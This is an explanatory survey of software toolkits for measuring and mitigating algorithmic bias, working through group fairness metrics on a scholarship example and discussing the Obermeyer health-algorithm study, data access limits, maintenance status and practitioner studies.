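# Toolkits for measuring and mitigating algorithmic bias in machine learning

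## What fairness toolkits measure and where they intervene

A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures how a machine-learning model's decisions and errors differ between groups of people. Many toolkits also supply algorithms that reduce these differences. Banks, employers, colleges and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place or extra care, and developers usually judge these models by overall accuracy. A model can be accurate overall and still reject a much larger share of the deserving applicants in one group than in another. A toolkit breaks the results down by group so that developers can see such a gap and try to narrow it.

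Some fairness toolkits only compute metrics, while others also include mitigation algorithms. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) makes this distinction, and *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) sorts open-source Python libraries the same way.

To compare a model's errors between groups, a toolkit needs three facts about each person: the label, the model's prediction and a sensitive attribute. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower repaid. The prediction may be a yes or no, or a score that a threshold converts into one. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, by which the user groups people to check for bias. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes an IBM toolkit in which the user names the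 relevant columns when loading the data, and also states which label value is favourable and which group has historically had the advantage. The user has to supply this information because the software cannot infer it. For example, a positive prediction could lead to a scholarship or to an investigation.

Fairness toolkits give the user metrics by group, or a changed dataset or model. Before any model exists, the user can use the labels and the sensitive attribute to check how often each group has the favourable outcome in the training data. With predictions as well, the user can compare errors across groups. In the IBM toolkit, every mitigation algorithm takes in a dataset and returns another one, so the user can run the same metrics before and after mitigation.

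### Two groups, equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose a scholarship fund uses a model to select applicants who are likely to complete a degree. The fund tests the model on 1,000 past applicants whose outcomes it knows, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The label is positive for those who completed a degree. A confusion matrix counts the applicants in each of the four combinations of prediction and label.

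| Group A (600) | Completed | Did not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 240 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Not selected | 60 false negatives | 240 true negatives |

| Group B (400) | Completed | Did not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 84 true positives | 42 false positives |
| Not selected | 36 false negatives | 238 true negatives |

The basic rates are all fractions of these counts.

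| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct predictions among all applicants | 480/600 = 0.80 | 322/400 = 0.805 |
| Base rate | completers among all applicants | 300/600 = 0.50 | 120/400 = 0.30 |
| Selection rate | selected among all applicants | 300/600 = 0.50 | 126/400 = 0.315 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | selected among completers | 240/300 = 0.80 | 84/120 = 0.70 |
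| False positive rate (FPR) | selected among non-completers | 60/300 = 0.20 | 42/280 = 0.15 |
| Precision | completers among the selected | 240/300 = 0.80 | 84/126 = 0.67 |

The model is about equally accurate for both groups, with accuracy half a percentage point higher for group B. But the TPR is lower for group B, where the model rejected three in ten applicants who completed a degree, compared with one in five in group A. Non-completers were also more likely to get a scholarship if they were from group A (0.20 against 0.15).

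Accuracy hides this because it is a weighted average of success on two kinds of people:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy for group B is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.805. Non-completers make up 70% of the group, so correct rejections account for most of this accuracy and offset the missed completers. A model that rejected every applicant from group B would still have an accuracy of 0.70 for that group.

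Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, warn that high overall accuracy can conceal much lower accuracy for people who are underrepresented in the training data. Computing accuracy separately for each group reveals that problem, but it does not reveal when groups with equal accuracy differ in the kinds of error they receive.

The table does not show whether the model is unfair to group B. A defender could point out that the model selects 31.5% of group B when only 30% completed a degree, so the group gets slightly more scholarships than its completion record would suggest. A critic would point to the completers the model did not select. Formal fairness criteria, such as demographic parity (equal selection rates), specify in advance which of these comparisons counts.

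### Three places to intervene

A training procedure uses training data to produce a finished model, which then makes decisions. Mitigation methods differ in the stage of this process at which they intervene.

- Pre-processing changes the training data before a model learns from them, for instance by giving more weight to completers from group B.
- In-processing changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the usual penalty for mistakes.
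- Post-processing changes the finished model's decisions, for instance by lowering the score that an applicant from group B needs.

The choice of where to intervene depends partly on access. A college that buys a model from a vendor may see only its scores, which rules out pre-processing and in-processing. Post-processing needs no retraining, and Bellamy and colleagues give this as a reason for using it on existing models.

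### When the label is wrong

Of the six rates above, only the selection rate can be computed without labels, though the model that makes the selections was trained on them. The accuracy of the other five depends on the record of who completed a degree.

If 40 of the 238 true negatives in group B left college because they ran out of money, and would have finished with a scholarship, then a fund that wants to find people who would succeed with its support should count them as false negatives. Group B then has 160 people the model should have selected, of whom it selected 84, so the TPR drops from 0.70 to 0.525. A toolkit that uses the completion column would still report 0.70. Grades have similar defects as a label. Kizilcec and Lee note that unequal access to learning resources, grader bias and the psychological pressure of negative stereotypes can all lower the grades of historically disadvantaged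 students.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used on a very large scale to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex conditions. They had access, rare for outsiders, to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, and to the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically qualified for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8.

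The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, as a proxy for how much care the patient would need, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A toolkit run on the scores and the costs would have shown little bias. But Obermeyer and colleagues also found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which they attributed to unequal access to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients. Because the algorithm used cost as a proxy for need, it underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients.

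To estimate the effect of the bias, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure represents an algorithm with no racial gap in health at a given score, which is a more demanding standard than training on a different label. Later accounts sometimes describe the increase as the effect of changing the label, as *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* does (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026).

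Actual retraining had a smaller but still large effect. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on different labels and compared the highest-risk 3% of patients under each. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers and the company also replaced the cost label with an index of cost and health, leaving the inputs and training process unchanged. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

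The economist David Autor puts the general problem into symbols in his lecture *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025). Let Y* be the quantity that matters, here medical need, and Ỹ the label that stands in for it. The label can be right on average, E[Ỹ] = E[Y*], and still run too low for one group and too high for the other:

E[Ỹ − Y* | Black] < 0 and E[Ỹ − Y* | White] > 0

A toolkit compares predictions with the recorded outcome, Ỹ, because the true outcome, Y*, is not in the data. Autor gives two examples of how they can differ: crime records partly reflect where police look for crime, and hiring models trained on supervisors' ratings pick up the supervisors' preferences.

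Software can help people choose a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents a method called AEquity and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough for the method to pick the least biased of three candidate labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions). Someone must still think of the better label and record it before the method can pick it.

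### When the sensitive attribute is missing

Obermeyer's team could compare Black and White patients because the hospital had asked patients their race. Many developers have no such record. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Nearly all said access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data generally had age and gender. Outside employment, health care and some financial services, few practitioners had data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias. External consultants and firms that sell software to other businesses had the least data. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the interviews are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common each one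 is.

Privacy law explains part of the shortage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data on race but not to data on age or gender, which matches the data available to the interviewees. Company caution also contributes. Several practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that their requests for data had stalled over whether the company needed to collect it.

Anti-discrimination law can require companies to collect data on race and sex, or forbid it. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019) explain in *Awareness in Practice* that US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex, while the law largely bars other consumer lenders from doing so because regulators feared that collecting the data would itself encourage discrimination. The lack of data complicated compensation after federal agencies found in 2013 that Ally Financial, a car-loan company, had overcharged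 more than 230,000 minority borrowers. No one had a list of these borrowers, so the consumer finance regulator estimated race from surnames and addresses, and some white customers received compensation cheques by mistake.

European law now gives providers more room to use sensitive data to address bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that amendments to the EU's AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, limit re-use, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The law firm DLA Piper stresses that providers must meet all the safeguards.

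### Why deleting the attribute does not remove bias

Removing the sensitive attribute from a model's inputs does not guarantee that the model will stop discriminating. The health-care algorithm discriminated even though it had no access to race. Other inputs can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the attribute. An address often indicates a person's race, and a list of advanced courses on a scholarship application also indicates what kind of school the applicant attended.

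Clues that are weak individually can reveal a person's group when combined. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 25 independent yes-or-no facts are each true of 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Any one fact identifies a person's group 60% of the time, but a simple majority count over all 25 is right about 85% of the time. Facts about real people overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a model with hundreds of inputs has many clues to combine.

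Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs can even be counterproductive. Kizilcec and Lee cite a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) of a model that predicted college success for use in admissions. Adding race to the inputs made the model more accurate and raised the share of Black applicants whom it predicted to succeed. However, Yu and colleagues (2021) found that demographic inputs made no difference to the performance or fairness of a model that predicted college dropout. A developer who deletes the attribute from the dataset altogether can no longer compute any of the rates by group.

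## The main toolkits and how developers use them

Microsoft began Fairlearn in May 2018, and IBM released AI Fairness 360 that September. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) described these in *OxonFair* as the two most popular fairness toolkits. Both offer metrics and mitigation. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, started as an auditing tool for data scientists and policymakers. Google's Fairness Indicators works with TensorFlow, the company's machine-learning framework. The Fairness Indicators installation package includes the What-If Tool, an interactive display that lets a user edit one person's details and see whether the prediction changes. OxonFair, which Delaney and colleagues built at the University of Oxford, is the most recent of the five toolkits in the table below.

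| Toolkit | What the user supplies | What it measures | What it can change | Tasks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | A dataset object with features, labels and sensitive attributes | Over 71 metrics at launch, for groups and individuals | Training data, training procedure or decisions | Mainly binary classification on tabular data | Many methods have a fixed fairness criterion; its group-threshold methods handle only two groups |
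| Fairlearn | Separate arrays of labels, predictions and sensitive attributes | Any suitable metric function, group by group | Training data, training procedure or decisions | Classification and regression, mainly on tabular data | No guarantee of fairness; no built-in tuning of model settings |
| Aequitas, with Aequitas Flow | A table with one row per person | Group metrics based on the confusion matrix | Nothing at first; Aequitas Flow added all three kinds of mitigation | Binary classification on tabular data | No regression |
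| Fairness Indicators | Predictions from a model, divided into groups of users | Common group metrics at several thresholds | Nothing | Binary and multiclass classification | Measurement only |
| OxonFair | A trained classifier, validation data and group membership | Group metrics based on the confusion matrix | Decisions, through a threshold for each group | Binary classification of tabular data, text and images | No individual fairness; the search slows sharply as groups are added |

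### How the toolkits handle data

AI Fairness 360 stores data in a dataset object that holds each person's features (the model's inputs), label and sensitive attributes. It stores a model's predictions in a second dataset that differs from the first only in its labels. The toolkit's metric classes need only the first dataset to compare base rates between groups, but need both to compare true positive rates. Whenever an algorithm modifies the data, the toolkit creates a new dataset object that records the algorithm's details and points to the previous version, so developers can trace the changes.

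Bellamy and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to add their own methods to this common format. Within days of the release, an outside researcher submitted his group's mitigation algorithm and said the code had been easy to follow, though Bellamy and colleagues caution that they cannot generalise from one contributor. However, a developer has to convert the data into the common format before computing even a simple rate.

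Fairlearn requires less preparation. Its central class, MetricFrame, takes one or more metric functions, along with arrays of the labels, the predictions and the sensitive attribute. It splits the data by group and applies each function to each group. The developer could then request, for instance, the difference between the two scholarship groups' TPRs (0.10) or their ratio (0.875). Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fairlearn* that the class follows the conventions of scikit-learn and pandas, two standard Python libraries for machine learning and data analysis. Developers can also supply their own metrics. The scholarship fund might write one that adds up the money it spent on students who dropped out.

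The same predictions can get different fairness scores in different toolkits. Equalized odds requires equal TPRs and equal FPRs, and the scholarship model has a TPR gap of 0.10 and an FPR gap of 0.05. Fairlearn's "equalized odds difference" is the larger gap, 0.10. AI Fairness 360's "average odds difference" is the mean of the two, −0.075, which is negative because the toolkit subtracts the privileged group's rates from the other group's. If the fund's policy allowed a gap of up to 0.08, the model would fail on Fairlearn's metric and pass on AI Fairness 360's.

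Aequitas takes a table in which each row contains a person's label, the model's score and any number of sensitive attributes, according to its PyPI page. The original toolkit could only audit a model from such a table. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) added 15 methods, 11 datasets and a system for running whole experiments. A developer lists the methods, data and settings to try in a configuration file. The software then trains the models, measures each one's performance and fairness, and plots the results. The plot marks the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

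Jesus and colleagues built this system because they found AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn hard to use for experiments. Both require other packages for basic steps such as splitting data and tuning the model's settings. They also found that classes within a toolkit behaved inconsistently. In AI Fairness 360, for example, the class for one pre-processing method lacked most of the functions its parent class defines, so a developer could not swap it for another method without rewriting code.

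The Fairness Indicators library is designed for very large datasets. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* explains that many existing tools work poorly on such datasets, and that Google needs tools for systems with billions of users. The library reports metrics for each group at several decision thresholds (cut-off scores), with confidence intervals, and lets users examine a particular group in more detail. A gap between groups at one threshold can shrink or reverse at another, which the scholarship fund's confusion matrices could not show because they describe only one threshold.

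### Choosing an algorithm or stating a goal

AI Fairness 360 collects methods from published research. It launched with nine mitigation algorithms, and a later copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 15 entries. The documentation acknowledges that users may find it confusing to choose metrics and algorithms for their case, and links to guidance. Bellamy and colleagues defend the large number of metrics by arguing that no single one suits every context. Fairlearn has fewer algorithms, but developers can choose among several fairness criteria for the same algorithm.

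OxonFair instead has one mitigation method, which sets a separate score threshold for each group. The developer specifies what the thresholds should achieve by giving an objective, a constraint and a value. The scholarship fund could ask for the highest accuracy subject to a TPR of at least 0.80 in every group. Group A already meets this condition, but in group B the fund would have to select at least 96 of the 120 applicants who completed a degree, up from 84. Delaney and colleagues argue that this lets policymakers and specialists specify the harm they want to prevent, instead of accepting the criterion an algorithm's inventor chose. A hospital, for instance, might care more about finding at least 90% of sick patients in every group than about making two rates equal.

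The toolkit searches through combinations of thresholds, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In a test on census data, the search took 0.04 seconds with two groups and 42.9 seconds with five, while Fairlearn's in-processing method took 20 seconds with two and 47 seconds with five. Most fairness analyses involve few groups, so the slowdown may seldom matter, but it would soon affect a developer who wanted to combine race, sex and age.

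OxonFair also chooses its thresholds on validation data, meaning examples the developer did not use to train the model. Delaney and colleagues showed why this can matter by training models that fitted their training data perfectly. Such a model makes no errors on that data, so an algorithm that equalises errors there has nothing to correct. With Fairlearn's in-processing method, a decision tree trained on census data had no gap in TPR on its training data but a gap of 8.8 percentage points on new data. With OxonFair, the gap on new data was 1.1 points, and accuracy was 81% with both toolkits. On a medical dataset, the gap was 11.8 points with Fairlearn and 2.9 with OxonFair, though accuracy was two points lower with OxonFair.

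These tests somewhat favour OxonFair. The models used default settings that encouraged overfitting, and the researchers made the medical dataset unfair by removing half of the men without complications. They acknowledge that careful tuning can avoid overfitting on tabular data, where they consider OxonFair largely comparable with Fairlearn. The advantage matters more for models that classify text and images, which often fit their training data almost perfectly.

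Setting thresholds by group requires knowing each person's group when the model makes a decision. If this information is missing, OxonFair can train a second classifier to predict it. Delaney and colleagues describe their method as a form of positive discrimination and warn that using it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. An employer or lender therefore needs legal advice before using group-specific thresholds.

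### Which toolkits are still maintained

Fairlearn is in active development. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a site that distributes Python packages, dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026, about eight months after the previous release. Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for version 0.15.0. Besides the basic comparisons, the user guide now covers confidence intervals and intersecting groups, such as Black women. The project moved from Microsoft to independent governance in 2021, although three of the six maintainers who wrote the 2023 paper still worked at Microsoft.

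AI Fairness 360 has been maintained much less actively. piwheels' *aif360* dates its latest release, version 0.6.1, to 8 April 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/Trusted-AI/AIF360* still listed that version as the latest almost two years later. An older snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, recorded two code changes in a year, 210 open issues and about 21,700 downloads in a month. Downloads include automatic installations, so the number of users is probably much smaller, but the toolkit is clearly still in use.

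Aequitas has a similar record. Safety CLI's *Aequitas* dates version 1.0.0 to 30 January 2024. Two years later, Cloudsmith's *aequitas* still listed it as the last stable release, with about 5,000 downloads a week. The toolkit has become more useful to companies since 2018, when Bellamy and colleagues noted that its licence prohibited commercial use. It now has the permissive MIT licence.

A toolkit that is no longer updated can still calculate metrics such as the true positive rate correctly, but the other packages it depends on can cause practical problems. AI Fairness 360's documentation lists support for Python 3.8 to 3.11, and Python has had several releases since. The documentation also recommends installing the toolkit in a separate environment, because it requires specific versions of many packages, which may conflict with a developer's other projects. A company that wants to run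 the same fairness check every month for years may prefer Fairlearn for this reason alone, or may write its own code for the few metrics it needs.

Newer tools support developers in other ways. FairBench, a Python library from the EU-funded MAMMOth project, breaks existing bias measures into parts that users can recombine, for instance to compare many groups at once. The same project produced the MAI-BIAS toolkit. FairLint-DL adds fairness checks to the code editor. Bita offers a conversational assistant for fairness testing, which could help developers who do not know which test to run, a common difficulty among users of the older libraries.

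### What developers do with the toolkits

Das, Uddin and colleagues looked for evidence of use in public code. For *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, they searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in March 2025 for projects that mentioned any of 13 fairness libraries. Of the 1,885 repositories they found, many only mentioned a library in a comment, imported one without using it, or used unrelated software with the same name. After analysing the code and checking the results by hand, they kept 204 repositories.

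About 71% of these were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials and trials of mitigation methods. The other 60 repositories addressed practical problems, including credit approval, patient retention and restaurant inspections. The researchers excluded practical projects with only one contributor, so the true share of practical work on GitHub is probably higher than 29%. Companies also keep most of their code private. The study is therefore good evidence of how people learn the toolkits in public, but much weaker evidence of how banks or employers use them.

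In one repository, a developer used AI Fairness 360 to study the Metropolitan Police's use-of-force records. The developer loaded the records with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, trained a model to predict whether a person had a weapon, and measured how its errors and selection rates differed between ethnic groups. The developer then reweighted the training data and recalculated the dataset metrics. In another repository, a developer used Aequitas to check whether a model's errors in estimating the length of hospital stays differed by race and gender.

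Among the 60 practical repositories, 83% used what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, such as counts of false positives and false negatives. Only 17% directly used a ready-made group fairness metric, and none used metrics for individuals or for subgroups within a group. Developers may still have compared groups without a ready-made metric, for example by counting errors separately for men and women. The utility category may also include code that measures nothing, since one repository the researchers describe used a Fairness Indicators function that only converts data into another format.

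For mitigation, developers used in-processing most often (45% of uses), followed by pre-processing (38%) and post-processing (17%). Post-processing may be the least common because most people who publish code on GitHub train their own models and so don't need to work around a vendor's. Developers also chose different methods for projects with the same purpose. Those working on credit approval used all three kinds, and the study found no agreed practice for choosing among them.

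Das and colleagues then examined 989 issues and 3,223 comments on the libraries' own GitHub pages. They used a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, to sort these contributions into 33 clusters, then merged the clusters by hand into ten topics. Questions about datasets made up 33% of the contributions, and requests for opinions another 20%. People requesting opinions asked, for example, which fairness problems to look for and which metric to use. Other people asked how to handle several sensitive attributes together or how two metrics differed, and one suggested that AI Fairness 360 reconsider its use of the words "bias" and "prejudice".

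Only 1% of the discussion fell under the topic the researchers labelled "troubleshooting", although the study's summary emphasises bugs. Installation problems and some dataset errors were counted under other topics, so the real share of technical trouble was larger. The discussions also mix users' questions with maintainers' debates about design, such as whether to rely on an outside package. They are good evidence that people struggle to decide what to measure, but less useful for estimating how many developers struggle, because those who give up on a toolkit rarely post about it.

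### The box-ticking objection

Critics worry that toolkits encourage developers to treat fairness as a box to tick. Toolkits make metrics easy to compute, and a developer under pressure may take an acceptable number as proof that the work is done. The developer then has little reason to ask whether the label is right, whether the harm lies elsewhere, or whether anyone should use the system at all.

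In an extreme case, a metric can improve without helping the people it is supposed to protect. EthicML, one of the 13 libraries in the GitHub study, includes a method that equalises selection rates by flipping predictions at random. To match group A's selection rate of 0.50, the scholarship fund would have to select 74 more applicants from group B. If it drew them at random from the 274 it had rejected, about 10 would be people who completed a degree and about 64 people who did not. The gap in selection rates would disappear, but precision for group B would fall from 0.67 to 0.47, and most of the completers the model had missed would still have no scholarship. None of the practical repositories used this method, which suggests that developers do not simply choose the quickest way to get a good score.

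Three studies from 2021 to 2023 observed practitioners more closely. In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues had 20 machine-learning practitioners use toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario, then surveyed and interviewed them. The toolkits strongly influenced the participants' decisions, but the researchers found much to improve in how the toolkits presented results. This makes the objection more serious, since people who rely on a result need to understand what it leaves out.

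For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners, who thought aloud as they worked with toolkits, and then ran an anonymous survey. They concluded that toolkits should do more to help practitioners relate fairness to the context of their system and discuss it with colleagues. For example, a data scientist can compute a gap in true positive rates without help, but may need a college's advisers to explain why some students leave and its managers to decide which errors matter most.

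In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners with different backgrounds to develop a machine-learning model and compared how they worked with and without toolkits. They concluded that toolkits could improve practice or harm it, and found that personal and organisational factors shaped how people used them. This suggests that the same software can prompt one team to look harder for problems and give another a reason to stop, which does not support a general claim that toolkits cause box-ticking. All three studies had small samples or artificial tasks, and participants used toolkit versions that are now several years old.

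Toolkit developers accept much of the criticism. Weerts and colleagues state that nobody can fully remove bias from a system or guarantee its fairness, because some of the causes are social. Fairlearn's documentation avoids legal terms so that users do not mistake a metric for a test of legal compliance, and its examples describe realistic uses and the people they could harm. Delaney and colleagues warn against using fair machine learning as a "sticking plaster" over faulty data. They want developers to correct errors in data collection first and adjust the model's decisions last.

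Such warnings help only the developers who read them, and developers can use a MetricFrame without reading the user guide. But a team without a toolkit can also stop at a convenient number, such as overall accuracy, which hides even more. Employers have more power than toolkit designers over whether teams do this. Weerts and colleagues say that a fairness assessment may sometimes lead a practitioner to argue against deploying a system at all, but a practitioner can do that only where managers are willing to listen.

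## Metrics that compare groups

A team that looks beyond overall accuracy still has to decide which rates ought to be equal. Toolkits offer dozens of metrics for this, but most are versions of three ideas. Write Ŷ for the decision (1 if the fund selects the applicant), Y for the label (1 if the applicant completed a degree) and G for the group. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same". *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* sorts the group metrics in this way:

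- Independence (Ŷ ⊥ G): the groups have the same selection rate.
- Separation (Ŷ ⊥ G | Y): among people with the same outcome, the groups have the same selection rate.
- Sufficiency (Y ⊥ G | Ŷ): among people who received the same decision, the groups have the same rate of positive outcomes.

Calibration, one of the criteria, applies to scores, but the scholarship example has so far had only decisions. Suppose the model gives every applicant it selects a score of 0.8 and every applicant it rejects a score of 0.2. TP, FP, FN and TN are the four counts in each group's confusion matrix.

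| Criterion | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.15 |
| Predictive parity | Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Calibration | Completion rate at each score, which must match the score | completers with the score / all applicants with the score | 0.80 at score 0.8, 0.20 at score 0.2 | 0.67 at score 0.8, 0.13 at score 0.2 |

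The model fails all five, and the failures suggest opposite conclusions. Among applicants who complete their degrees, those from group B are less likely to get a scholarship than those from group A, which looks like bias against group B. But group B recipients complete their degrees less often than group A recipients, which looks like a lower bar for group B.

### Independence: equal selection rates

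Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The scholarship model's selection rates differ by 0.185. The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, giving 0.315/0.50 = 0.63. Under the four-fifths rule, American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and many developers have adopted 0.8 as a general test of fairness. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* calls this a misuse, because the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law.

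Demographic parity does not use the label, which is an advantage when the label may be unreliable. According to Fairlearn's guide, using this criterion assumes either that the data misrepresent the world or that they accurately describe an unjust situation. If neither is true, a gap in selection rates may mean very little.

Because the criterion ignores the label, a careless selection process can also satisfy it. The guide borrows an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company hires the same share of applicants from two groups but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits then perform worse, and their group acquires a bad track record because of how the company hired.

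Demographic parity is the wrong target when the groups differ in something that should affect the decision. In 1973, men who applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, were more likely to get in than women, but women tended to apply to the more competitive departments. According to Fairlearn's guide, a comparison within departments found bias against women in only four of 85 departments and against men in six.

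Conditional demographic parity makes this kind of comparison, requiring equal rates only among people who share some legitimate characteristic, here the department. *Group Fairness Metrics* illustrates it with pay. If women earn less than men partly because they work fewer hours, equalising total income would mean paying women more per hour. But someone has to judge whether the characteristic is legitimate. If the employer offers women fewer hours, a comparison that controls for hours will hide the problem.

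The impact ratio can mislead because it depends on which outcome the user counts. Suppose a company dismisses 1% of group A and 2% of group B. Group B's dismissal rate is twice as high, but the ratio of retention rates is 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, so an auditor who saw only that figure would find nothing wrong.

### Separation: equal error rates

Equal opportunity requires the groups to have equal TPRs, meaning P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with Y = 0, which means equal FPRs. A perfectly accurate model satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates are. It would violate demographic parity here because it would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

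A model can satisfy equalized odds and still have unequal selection rates, although Fairlearn's guide describes equalized odds as stricter than demographic parity. If group B had group A's TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.20, the model would select 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 38% of group B, compared with 50% of group A.

Equal opportunity is the wrong criterion when a positive prediction harms the person. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to decide whom to investigate for fraud, and the model flags 80% of fraudulent claimants in each of two groups. The model satisfies equal opportunity even if it flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 15% in the other. Fairlearn's guide recommends equal opportunity for cases where missed positives do much more harm than extra false positives.

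Equalized odds would reveal the fraud model's problem. But an FPR also depends on who is in the pool, so a gap between groups can be misleading. If a badly targeted recruitment drive brings in 140 more scholarship applicants from group B who have no chance of completing a degree, and the model rejects them all, group B's FPR falls from 0.15 to 0.10 (42 out of 420). The gap with group A doubles, even though the model's decisions about the earlier applicants haven't changed.

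Both criteria also rely on the label being the right thing to predict, so neither would have fixed the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. They compare groups at a single threshold, whereas ABROCA, a metric from education research, compares them across all thresholds.

### Sufficiency: precision and calibration

Predictive parity requires equal precision in both groups, or P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B). Full sufficiency also requires equal completion rates among rejected applicants. In the scholarship example, those rates are 0.20 and 0.13.

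Precision does not count the people the model should have selected but didn't. If the fund selected only ten applicants from group B and eight of them completed a degree, its precision would be 0.80 in both groups, but it would have turned away 112 of group B's 120 completers. Predictive parity is therefore the wrong criterion when the concern is that an organisation overlooks capable people.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score, requiring that P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for each score s and group g. With the scores assumed above, the model is calibrated for group A but overestimates the chance of completion for group B at both score levels. A fund that relied on the scores would expect about 156 completers in group B but find 120. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker definition, in which a given score must correspond to the same probability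 of the outcome in both groups but need not equal that probability. This version suits tools that score people from 1 to 10.

Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. Suppose the fund selects 100 people from each group, all with calibrated scores of either 0.9 or 0.6. If 80 people in group A score 0.9, 84 of the 100 will complete. If only 20 people in group B score 0.9, 66 will complete, so precision differs by 18 percentage points between the groups.

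Scores can also be well calibrated for a group even when the model has little information about its members. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two groups would complete a degree, and that the model has detailed school records for one group and none for the other. It can give the first group scores from 0.05 to 0.90 and everyone in the second group 0.30. All the scores may be perfectly calibrated, but a fund that selects people above 0.5 will select no one from the second group. A lender could deliberately exclude a neighbourhood this way by leaving out the information that distinguishes good borrowers there from bad ones.

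### One criterion, several numbers

Equalized odds involves two gaps, which Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) can combine into different numbers, as in the scholarship example. The current documentation of both toolkits confirms this but also lists alternatives that make their results agree.

| Function | How it combines the gaps | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference | Larger gap, ignoring sign | 0.10 |
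| Fairlearn, the same with the "mean" option | Mean gap, ignoring sign | 0.075 |
| Fairlearn, equalized odds ratio | Smaller of the TPR ratio (0.875) and the FPR ratio (0.75) | 0.75 |
| AIF360, equalized odds difference | Larger gap, ignoring sign | 0.10 |
| AIF360, average absolute odds difference | Mean gap, ignoring sign | 0.075 |
| AIF360, average odds difference | Mean gap, keeping the sign | −0.075 |

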